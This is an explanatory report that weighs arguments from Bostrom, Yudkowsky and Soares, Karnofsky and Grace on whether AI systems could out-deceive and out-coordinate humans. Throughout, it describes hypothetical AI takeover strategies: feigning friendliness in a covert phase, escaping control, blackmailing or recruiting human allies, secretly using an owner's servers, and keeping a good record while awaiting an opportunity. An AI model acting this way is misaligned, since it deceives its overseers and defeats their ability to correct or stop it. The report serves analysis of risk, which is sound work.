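# Whether human skill at deception and coordination would matter in a contest with capable AI systems

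## What the contest is and what counts as an advantage in it

Humans have spread to every continent and crowded out, tamed or confined most of the large animals they met there, many of them stronger and faster than any person. The usual explanation is partly that people outwit their rivals and form far larger alliances than other animals do. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether these skills would protect people if AI systems ever worked against them, or whether such systems would be better at both.

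A contest here is a situation in which AI systems pursue an aim and people try to stop them. If a bank's trading software conceals its losses, the software and the bank's auditors are in a contest, even though it looks nothing like a war. Whether AI systems would ever have such aims is a separate question with a large literature. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog essay arguing that people could well lose, sets that question aside and supposes that AI systems do, for some reason, coordinate against humanity.

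Losing can mean very different things:

- **Local harm**: AI systems damage particular people, firms or places, and everyone else remains able to respond. An emptied bank account is local harm, and so is a hospital network that stops working for a week.
- **Takeover**: AI systems gain lasting control over people's affairs. Nobody has to die for this to happen.
- **Extinction**: every person dies.

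The "defeat" in the Cold Takes essay covers the last two. It means that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and the essay excludes subtle manipulation. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) instead distinguishes AI systems that destroy humanity quickly from those that gradually accumulate power and resources until the future is theirs. It matters which outcome someone has in mind because each requires very different things of the AI side. Fooling one clerk may be enough for local harm, but a takeover has to hold after people have noticed it, and AI systems that meant to outlast humanity would have to keep their own power stations running.

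Deception here means causing someone to hold a false belief in order to gain by it. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, honest or not, so a doctor who talks a patient out of smoking has persuaded without deceiving. Manipulation is influence that works by deceit, pressure or exploiting weaknesses in someone's judgement, so blackmail counts even when the threat is true. Coordination means several parties acting on a common plan, including parties that cannot fully trust each other. A coalition is a group of parties with partly different aims who combine against others. It may include both people and AI systems, so the people in a contest need not all be on one side.

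In this report, a capable AI system is one that is at least as good as a skilled person at most work that a person can do through a computer. This is close to the standard in the Cold Takes essay, where the system can do whatever a remote worker could. The closest systems in late 2026 are agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions over many steps. A strong agent can accept a goal in ordinary language, write and run programs, search the web, operate other software, check its own results and keep working for hours. Developers can set many copies to work on one job, and the copies can exchange messages and files. Agents do best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. They are less dependable in long, open-ended projects where somebody has to judge what is worth doing, and people still choose most of the goals and often step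 in. Today's agents therefore meet the definition in only some kinds of work.

### Where the human advantage comes from

Until the 1980s, most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved for dealing with the physical world, such as finding food, remembering safe places and making tools, and that complex societies were a by-product. In 1988 the primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten published a book arguing instead for what they named the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, that living for years among the same rivals and allies was a major reason primates became clever.

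Despite its name, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis applies as much to friendship, reconciliation and alliances as to trickery, according to *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018). Old World monkeys groom unrelated companions who later help them in fights. Monkeys also deceive each other. A young monkey that wants an adult's food screams as if under attack, its high-ranking mother drives the adult off, and the youngster gets the food. On this view, cheating and alliance-building draw on the same knowledge of who is related to whom, who outranks whom and who owes whom a favour.

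The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Among primates, species that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains. Byrne and Nadia Corp also compared how often different primate species deceive, and University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), the press notice for their study, reports that the size of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) predicts the rate well. But when researchers scale brain size against body size, diet predicts it better than any measure of social life, with fruit-eaters having larger brains than leaf-eaters. Great apes also fit the hypothesis poorly. They show some understanding of what others see and know, yet several monkey species without that ability live in larger groups. Byrne now thinks the hypothesis cannot fully explain why some animals are cleverer than others. He adds that most recorded animal deception needs no insight into another mind, since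 a quick learner with a good memory for its companions could pick up a trick from a lucky coincidence.

It isn't even clear that people beat chimpanzees at outguessing an opponent. Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, had pairs of chimpanzees press a left or right button on touch screens. One player won food if the two choices matched, and the other won if they differed. Such games have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. An observant opponent can exploit a player who strays from it. At equilibrium, the second player would choose right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time in the three versions of the game, and the chimpanzees did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. In the one version that people also played, human choices missed the equilibrium by 13.5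 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees.

The chimpanzees had far more practice and were playing against their own mothers or children, though their lead remained when the researchers compared only the first 400 rounds. The people also could not talk, which is the most important limitation for a contest. Martin and colleagues point out that this deprived them of an extraordinary ability, and they expect people to outperform chimpanzees in games where players gain by cooperating.

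That expectation fits a second explanation of human success, the cultural account, whose best-known advocate is the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. *The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2015) attributes human dominance to the ability of groups to connect and learn from one another, which it calls "collective brains", more than to innate intelligence. Each generation inherits a stock of knowledge, adds to it, drops some of it and passes on the rest. After enough generations, the stock contains tools and practices that no individual could have invented in a lifetime. Larger and better-connected populations accumulate knowledge faster.

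*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) supports this with cases in which intelligent people lost access to the stock. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition at King William Island. Franklin had two ships, a select crew and a large library, and had set out with food for three years. Everyone died of starvation and scurvy in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a millennium. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–1904 and learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals. His crew survived.

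A group can also lose knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these things but could not make them. They went without for about forty years, while their numbers fell, until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the skills.

Individual intelligence still matters. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) found in a computer experiment that groups built more complex virtual objects than any isolated person did in the same time, but that the players' own reasoning also mattered a good deal for new inventions.

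The two accounts disagree about what mind-reading is for. The Machiavellian view is that working out what others think and want helps in rivalry and alliance. Henrich (2023) argues in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that in humans the ability evolved first for learning from others and only later served trickery, and he suggests that chimpanzees may be the real masters of Machiavellian intelligence. He cites experiments in which children could use their insight into a partner either to learn from them or to manipulate them. The children used it to learn, even when they lost something by doing so.

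A species that survives by trusting what others tell it, often over its own experience, is vulnerable to false teaching, which matters in any contest with a skilled deceiver. Henrich argues that people also evolved defences, such as attending to whether a speaker's conduct shows that they really believe what they say. It is much less clear how well that defence works when people never see the speaker's conduct.

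### Children and apes on the same tests

In the best-known direct comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on them over several days. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and recognising what a person was trying and failing to do. The team chose children too young for school or reading so that formal education could not explain the result. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led on both kinds of task by about the same margin.

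They did not. The figures are percentages of correct responses:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and attention | 65 | 40 | 36 |

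Much of the social gap comes from learning by watching, which the study measured with a single task of three trials. On one of the communication tasks, gesturing to obtain a hidden reward, the three species did equally well. The study is decent evidence that people are specialised for learning from one another. It doesn't show whether they are specialised for deceiving one another, because nothing in the battery tested lying or alliance-building.

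There are other reasons for caution. The children beat both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes, and Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans might be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, a critique of this kind of research, objects that in a series of ape-child comparisons the apes sat in cages and the children did not, so species and testing conditions varied together. Herrmann and colleagues tested some of their apes through mesh, and the children had a parent in the room. These differences alone seem unlikely to have halved the apes' social scores while leaving the chimpanzees level with the children on physical tasks, though a barrier could well interfere more with reading a person than with finding food.

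Taken together, this research attributes most of the human advantage to pooled knowledge and joint action, and less of it to individual cunning. For AI systems to match that advantage, drawing on shared knowledge and acting in large numbers might matter more than lying better than the best confidence trickster.

### From having an advantage to winning

Whether the advantage would protect people depends on three further questions. The first is whether people now have it over AI systems, which researchers can partly test by comparing the two at persuading, deceiving and cooperating. The second is whether people would keep it as the systems improve. The comparison with other animals doesn't help here, because apes are not getting better at social learning from one year to the next. The third is whether it would decide the outcome, given who controls the machines and the power supplies. A side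 that is better at persuasion could still lose to opponents who can cut off the electricity, unless it misleads the people who operate the switches.

There are three positions on these questions. The Cold Takes essay argues that AI systems would be better manipulators, planners and allies than humans, and could win even with roughly human abilities if enough of them acted together. Grace argues that power comes from societies more than from intelligence, so a clever AI system would be only as powerful as its place in society allowed. The third position is that AI systems depend on machines, electricity and human overseers, and people could use that dependence to stop them.

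## The case that AI systems would be better manipulators, planners and allies

People argue for this position in two ways. Some expect AI systems to become much cleverer than people, and so able to outwit them easily. Others think roughly human abilities would be enough, because there could be so many copies of a capable AI system. Someone can reject the first argument and still accept the second.

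### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He expects AI systems to have very uneven skills, and he picks out six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to a system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself cleverer
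- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escaping control
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover

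A system need not start with all six skills. Bostrom thinks that one with strong AI research skills might build its own social skills. By the same reasoning, a system that could manipulate people but do little else might talk someone into giving it money and machines, then use them to improve itself. A system good at strategy could work out which missing skill to acquire first. If this is right, clumsiness with people is little comfort when a system is very good at something it could use to buy or build the missing skill.

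His takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that increasingly helps to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement and perhaps develops whatever superpowers it lacked. Third, in the covert phase, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it needs to. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Manipulation and strategy matter most in the covert phase, while the system still depends on people who could stop it.

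Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI system that out-argued every individual it met would not qualify, because it would also have to outdo all the governments, advertisers, friends and rival AI systems trying to influence the same people. Experiments in which an AI system persuades better than a person does in a single conversation therefore support a much weaker claim than his. But a takeover might not require a superpower, because misleading a few well-placed people could be enough if nobody was arguing the other side.

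An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states the premise that even an early superintelligence would have both the mental and the physical means to take control of everything on earth, including people. The six superpowers are all mental skills, so the physical means would have to come from people the system persuades or pays, or from machines it takes over.

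In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the inference that greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom attributes human dominance to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared brought no such gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice, and Davis asks what follows if the relation is more like that of an elephant to a mouse. This seems a good reply to anyone who treats power as a simple function of intelligence. It is weaker against the narrower claim about manipulation, since an ability to get people to do things is already a kind of power.

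A participant in the same reading group attributed human power to culture, as Henrich does, and added that AI systems may well be better than people at storing, retrieving and communicating knowledge too.

### The AI-box games

Bostrom's argument doesn't establish whether a much cleverer mind could talk people into acting against a firm resolution. The best-known attempt to settle this was a bet that involved no AI. In the early 2000s, people who discussed the risks of AI often proposed sealing an AI system in hardware, with only a text channel to its programmers, until the programmers were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on those risks, held that a mind well beyond human level would persuade someone to release it. He offered the bet to people who said they could not imagine being persuaded.

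Yudkowsky would play the AI, and the other person would play a gatekeeper who alone could let it out. They would talk by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper didn't let the AI out. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean that July for $20, and both let the AI out.

After the second game he wrote down rules for future players, which he says he had followed voluntarily in both games. The AI player could not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released did not count. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could drop out of character and could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Other rules helped the AI player. The gatekeeper could not consult friends, and the AI player decided the result of any test the gatekeeper ran, so an invented cure for cancer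 counted as a working cure.

Yudkowsky published the names, stakes and outcomes, but both players had promised not to reveal what they said. He reasoned that people who read a winning argument would tell themselves it could never have worked on them. He later gave one hint, saying he had used no especially clever trick and had done it "the hard way".

Yudkowsky played three more games for larger stakes, after people offered him as much as $5,000 if he could convince them to release the AI. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped. The player who lost that first game later wrote that he had been curious about the methods and hadn't cared about the money. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Others replied that money makes the game less realistic, because it gives the player a reason to refuse that the gatekeeper in the story lacks. That gatekeeper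 might sincerely conclude that release was best for the world. But real guards would often have similar reasons to refuse, such as their jobs and the law.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. The games suggest that some people who feel certain they would hold out can give in to a determined human within hours. Five games with self-selected players provide almost no evidence of how common this is, and without transcripts nobody can judge whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. The rules also excluded the most obvious defence, which is to require a second person's agreement. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers, but said he did not have time to run anything so complicated.

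### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", and *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the book's online supplement, describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI systems as "a dicey affair".

This version largely leaves out the gatekeeper, because developers now connect their systems to the internet and to large numbers of users. Another part of the supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, argues that an AI system in that position could get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a system to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also expect that a sufficiently clever system could take control of robots, and that companies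 might hand robots over anyway. They think a superintelligence might not need robots if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that AI systems could win supporters is GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model that tended to flatter people. When OpenAI turned it off, so many users demanded its return that some of the company's researchers were surprised. They point out that the model was not trying to gather followers, and infer that a clever system that did try could achieve far more. They also mention language models that planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it, and another whose output drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist.

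These cases show that machine-generated text can create attachment and get people to travel across a city. They are weak evidence about whether AI systems could recruit people for a contest, because the people involved risked very little. Complaining about a lost product is much less risky than helping to make a weapon, and nobody was trying to persuade the crowd not to go to the parade.

The book illustrates its argument with a fictional AI system called Sable, which has a human-like long-term memory and works as one unified mind. In *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the video channel AI in Context explains why the Sable in its own retelling instead runs as many separate copies and reasons in words, as current language models do. The channel's makers wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without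 a major design breakthrough, which brings their version close to the second argument.

### The argument without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Cold Takes essay, finds Bostrom's argument plausible but thinks the danger does not depend on it. His own version goes roughly as follows:

1. Somebody develops an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely.
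2. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer can immediately run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies earn money and find ways to use computers more efficiently. Both allow still more copies, perhaps billions.
4. The copies share an aim that people would oppose, and they coordinate.
5. They mostly behave well while their numbers grow and people give them more of the economy to run, possibly including military drones.
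6. They recruit human allies.
7. The allies help them obtain an "AI headquarters", meaning property with servers and factories that nobody else can easily shut down.
8. From there they build weapons and robots, or break into other people's computer systems, until they can overpower everyone else.

Manipulation matters most at the sixth step, and it requires much less skill than in Bostrom's account. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail and other threats, or by honestly promising that they will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. The AI systems could give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies could then rent servers and buy buildings in their own names. The authorities might find the AI systems' headquarters hard to detect because it would officially be human property.

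The copies might manage without allies at first. If they found security holes in their owner's servers, they could appear to be working hard for the company while using the machines for something else. A headquarters also wouldn't have to stay secret forever. Karnofsky thinks governments might hesitate to attack one that had enough weapons and human allies, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

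Karnofsky doesn't think running only a few copies of an AI system would make people safe. In a world with many idle computers, a single system that broke into some servers could copy itself, recruit a few people and rent more machines. He describes this situation using the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". From outside, the operation might look like a group of traders running a financial strategy.

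### How many copies

The second step rests on a short calculation. Computer scientists measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one basic sum on a pair of numbers. The formula is:

copies running for a year = FLOP used in training ÷ (FLOP per second to run one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky adapts his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumes that the system arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 FLOP to train, and uses 10^14 FLOP per second for each copy. Over a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, one copy would use about 3.15 × 10^21 FLOP. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year, which is his "several hundred million". That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population and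 over 100 times the number of people in the active and reserve US armed forces.

Both inputs are guesses. The compute assumed for running the system is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the compute assumed for training it is ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036. At 2021 prices, 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. Karnofsky chose numbers that fit an early arrival, and says Cotra's central assumptions would give even more copies because the training run would be larger.

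A real training run gives a much smaller answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model Grok 4. That is 2,000 times less than Karnofsky's figure. The number of copies then depends on the running cost:

| Training FLOP | FLOP per second for one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^14 (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
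| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^15 (Cotra's central estimate) | 16,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^14 (Karnofsky) | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 2 × 10^13 (a language model) | 790,000 |

The last row replaces the brain comparison with an assumed model that uses 100 billion of its internal numbers for each piece of a word, performs two operations with each number and produces 100 pieces a second. These are illustrative round numbers, not xAI's specifications. Every row also assumes that the developer devotes all the training hardware to running copies and that the chips work as efficiently as they did in training. Chips are usually less efficient when generating text, because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

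Other adjustments would raise the estimate. A copy that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as many as a full-time employee. If training took three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once as the formula gives. Newer models may also have been trained with more computing power than Grok 4, and each tenfold increase means ten times as many copies if the computing power needed to run each one stays the same.

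Even so, these numbers are closer to the workforce of a large technology company than to a rival population. Grok 4 also falls well short of step 1, so its copies could not fully replace workers. Reaching hundreds of millions of copies would require either vastly larger training runs or a long period of growth in which the copies pay for more hardware, which the formula leaves out because it covers only the first day. The formula also counts every copy as a member of one side, but the owner would want most of them to serve customers, and some might work for the people trying to stop the others.

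### Objections and replies

*Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a response to Karnofsky, objects that his argument assumes AI systems can coordinate fluidly, perhaps superhumanly, across their whole population. Karnofsky does assume this, and he offers little more on how it would work than a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. His argument depends heavily on this premise, because if only one copy in ten joined in, the AI side would be a tenth of the size, and the other nine might report it. Copies of a single model have the same training, which is some reason to expect them to share aims, but there is less reason to expect this of systems from competing developers.

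Karnofsky's reply to the balance-of-power argument relies on the same premise. Many people expect that if numerous companies and governments have AI systems, these will keep each other in check. He accepts this as a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about military technology, but thinks it fails if AI systems would rather side with each other than with their owners, because the outcome would then depend on how the total resources of AI systems compare with those of people.

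He uses a comparison to explain how software could be dangerous without a body. Suppose a population of highly skilled people, as large as Earth's and growing fast, lived on another planet and tried to bring down civilization on Earth using only the internet. He thinks people on Earth should worry about that, and should worry about AI systems for the same reason. The comparison helps show how much someone can do remotely, but the attackers in it have their own planet and power stations, whereas AI systems would start out on machines that their opponents could reach.

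Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as AI systems caught stealing or lying, but doubts that these would lead people to stop a takeover. In civil wars and revolutions, he says, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. Humans defending against a takeover could move just as quickly, so much depends on which side recognises its opportunity first. Almost everyone would lose from a takeover, which would give people a stronger common interest than the two sides of a civil war have.

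Critics also doubt that the roll-out would be fast. The first developer might be ahead of its competitors for only six months to two years, and in that time it would have to find useful work for an enormous workforce of AI copies. It would have to divide up the tasks, check the results and stop the copies getting in each other's way, though copies could do some of this managing. New medicines and machines also need prototypes, trials and official approval, which more desk workers would do little to speed up. A slower roll-out would give people more time to catch misbehaviour while there were few copies.

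The scenario also requires large numbers of copies to plan and recruit without their owners noticing, or at least without anyone acting on what they notice. Karnofsky offers his steps only as examples, and argues that people shouldn't count on any particular safeguard against so many copies. International rivalry could strengthen his case. Governments racing to build AI might put it in fortified sites with their own electricity and a small, isolated staff, and such sites would already have most of what the AIs need in a headquarters.

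### Small forces that won through allies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the course of AI, used historical precedents in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that one party can take over without starting with more power than everyone else combined or growing much faster than they do. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

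Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a small expedition and allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule. By one estimate, native allies made up 98% of the army that defeated the empire. Francisco Pizarro had only a few hundred men in Peru, but he exploited a civil war, captured the emperor Atahualpa and used the Inca chain of command for his own ends. At about the same time, Afonso de Albuquerque seized important trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, often with local forces fighting beside him. Kokotajlo interprets these cases as evidence that modest advantages in technology and strategy let small groups direct much larger ones.

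The conquerors also had advantages that an AI system would lack. They had bodies and could fight, and many of their opponents had never faced steel armour or horses. *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of guesses about what further reading would show, ranks armour first among Cortés's technologies, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but with only 20% confidence in that order. Disease also helped, and the list predicts that in Peru it did so mainly by reducing the number of native troops and setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

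Kokotajlo responds to the objection about disease with the fair point that it played no part in Albuquerque's success. But Albuquerque, helped by ships and cannon, took ports rather than a large inland empire. His example therefore supports only the claim that a small force can win that smaller kind of victory without the help of disease.

Any estimate of how often small expeditions win would also have to count the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, had not investigated the cases in detail, and does not think one set of cases proves anything about AI.

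The story of a few clever Spaniards outwitting an empire is also suspect, because Spaniards wrote much of it. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that their accounts present the conquest as a just war and make the native population seem childlike. Many of Cortés's allies presumably saw it as their own war against the Aztecs, which some foreigners with useful weapons had joined.

That reading makes the analogy more relevant to AI systems in one respect. Sensible people who were loyal to their own side could still ally with Cortés if they cared more about a nearby enemy than about what the newcomers might do afterwards, and governments or companies that relied on AI systems against a rival could make the same mistake. AI systems would also communicate with potential allies more easily than Cortés did, since he needed interpreters and they already write fluently in most major languages. But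 his allies added soldiers to an army that could already fight, whereas an AI system without robots would need its allies for every physical task.

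## The case that power comes from societies more than from intelligence

Grace, like Henrich, attributes human power more to shared knowledge than to individual minds. She therefore disputes an argument often made in introductions to the dangers of AI, that humans came to dominate other animals because they were more intelligent, so anything more intelligent than humans would dominate them. If she is right, an AI system that was merely cleverer than any one person would gain much less power than this argument assumes.

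*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* calls people with such views "how-skeptics", because they doubt that AI systems could take over even if they became far more intelligent than people. It cites a British poll in which 34% of the respondents who put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1% said they didn't believe AI would be able to defeat humanity.

### Alice, Bob and the atomic bomb

Grace imagines Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American of today. Fetching water might take Alice all day, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from other continents. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob also has far better ways of coordinating with other people, such as banks, instant messages and the internet, while the largest joint effort in Alice's life may be an occasional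 meeting of several tribes.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that Newton wasn't necessarily cleverer than Archimedes, but lived later and had more to build on. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski suggests that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make microchips again.

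These examples compare people from different societies. Intelligence might still bring great power within a single society, but Grace doubts that too, since geniuses today live much like their neighbours. Someone twice as clever as anyone else earns more and buys a larger share of the same technology, rather than getting technology that is twice as good.

Grace then applies this to weapons. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, a brilliant mathematician, did not drastically shorten it. She thinks it plausible that the project would have needed twice as much labour without certain people, though she suspects they were mostly managers. On this view, anyone who expects a slightly superhuman system to invent better weapons by itself is confusing one person's output with a society's, an error of a factor of about a hundred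 thousand.

That factor assumes that people's efforts add up, and Grace points out in a footnote that sometimes they don't. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10, the first AI system to solve a 10 surpasses all of humanity at mathematics by being slightly better than the best mathematician. Efforts mostly do add up when people build a bomb. Deceiving a particular well-guarded person may be more like the mathematics, because adding more mediocre liars doesn't produce the skill of an excellent one.

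### What people let AI systems do

Grace's next premise is about what she calls affordances, the things a society lets someone do, such as own property, sign contracts, vote or give orders. Bob would be far more powerful as president without being any cleverer. An AI system that has read everything Bob's society knows may still lack the rights and positions that let people use that knowledge.

For example, most people gain power by selling their work and keeping the wages, but an AI system's wages would probably go to its owner. The system could do an enormous amount of valuable work and still own nothing. Grace allows that it might covertly gain some influence, for instance by writing advertisements that also slightly further its own aims. But she sees no more reason for it to build up a private stock of technology than for a household to do so.

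This seems right about formal rights, but people can lend their affordances to a system that has none, as the allies in Karnofsky's scenario do when they rent servers in their own names. People also hand over a good deal for convenience. For example, an agent that books travel has to be able to spend money. Grace sketches a future in which AI systems have no property, votes or pay, but are very persuasive and claim to be an oppressed minority, so there is a constant risk that people will give them power. The main safeguard in that future is widespread understanding of the systems' goals. Withholding affordances only protects people who can't be talked into granting them, so the question of manipulation still needs an answer even if the premise is right.

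Lack of trust also handicaps AI systems, because nobody understands them well enough to be sure what they value or how they will behave in a given case. A system with slightly wrong aims does a slightly worse job, and even a system with the right aims is a risk to employ if the employer can't verify those aims. Where trustworthiness matters, Grace expects employers to prefer people using simpler software unless the AI system is much better.

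That exception matters more as the systems improve. The handicap also depends on what employers believe. An AI system that behaved well for years while waiting for an opportunity would build up an excellent record, so distrust would hold it back much less than it would a careless system.

### How much room there is above the best people

Headroom is how much better than the best people it is possible to be at a task. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful person already plays perfectly. Fork design has very little, because a simple handle with prongs already provides most of a fork's value. Weather forecasting may have little because small disturbances grow until the result is unpredictable, even to a very intelligent forecaster. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but thinks it is an open question how much there is in the tasks that would matter for taking power.

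Predicting and manipulating people is the important skill in a contest. Grace describes a world in which there is little room to do this better than humans do: human behaviour stays hard to predict, people soon learn to resist better advertisements, and superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defence lawyers. The last example helps people only if they have AI systems that work for them.

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation. They say a large advantage in intelligence helps little when trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But parents often get toys away from children by offering a swap or waiting until bedtime. Dogs and toddlers are also hard to persuade partly because they can't follow an argument or weigh a promise. Adults can do both, so a persuader has more ways to influence them. Experiments can partly measure how much more persuasive than people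 a system could be, so the question doesn't have to rest on analogy.

Grace expects more headroom in competitive tasks, where a player needs only to be better than the opponent. Chess shows how large it can be. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest rating any human has reached as 2882 and says that the best programs exceed 3600. These ratings use the Elo system, in which the weaker player's expected share of the points is:

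expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

With a gap of 718 rating points, the best human player in history would expect to score about 1.6 points in 100 games. This figure is uncertain because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other. Still, after people had studied chess for centuries, their best player was far from the limit of possible skill. But chess gives both sides the same pieces, and Grace argues that AI systems would start at a disadvantage in a contest with humans.

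Nate Soares answered this part of her case in one line on Twitter, writing that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist". Ribosomes are the structures in cells that assemble proteins from genetic instructions. Soares seems to mean that machinery this powerful is physically possible, and that people can't design an equivalent mainly because they haven't worked out how. If so, a better thinker could gain abilities that all of human society lacks. Ribosomes are good evidence that engineering could go well beyond what people have achieved. They are weaker evidence that a system could make such advances by thinking, because evolution produced ribosomes through an immense number of trials. They also aren't evidence about how far anyone can manipulate people.

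### Elephants, emus and clever people

Grace also points to cases where the more intelligent party has not taken charge. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, yet they do not rule gnats, and they do not obviously control their surroundings any better.

Cegłowski gives several such examples. Albert Einstein could not have persuaded a reluctant cat to get into a carrier, and if he had used force, the cat might have resisted successfully. Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, couldn't even have tried force, and Cegłowski compares him to an AI system on a server that has to talk people into doing things. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with truck-mounted machine guns to kill emus that were damaging farms, but the birds scattered and the soldiers gave up.

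These cases are less reassuring than they sound. Hawking could have beaten the cat by asking someone else to put it in the carrier. The emus withstood one badly chosen method, but Australians later killed many more of them by paying bounties to hunters. Elephants hardly compete with gnats, and when they compete with people for land, they usually lose. But people owe those victories to guns, fences and governments more than to any individual's brain, so Grace could fairly cite the same cases in support of her view.

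Her evidence about people is better. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Many people who become very rich or famous through their minds are writers, actors and comedians, who impress audiences with their intelligence. She thinks if intelligence were so useful for strategy, the people who use it to make decisions should do at least as well.

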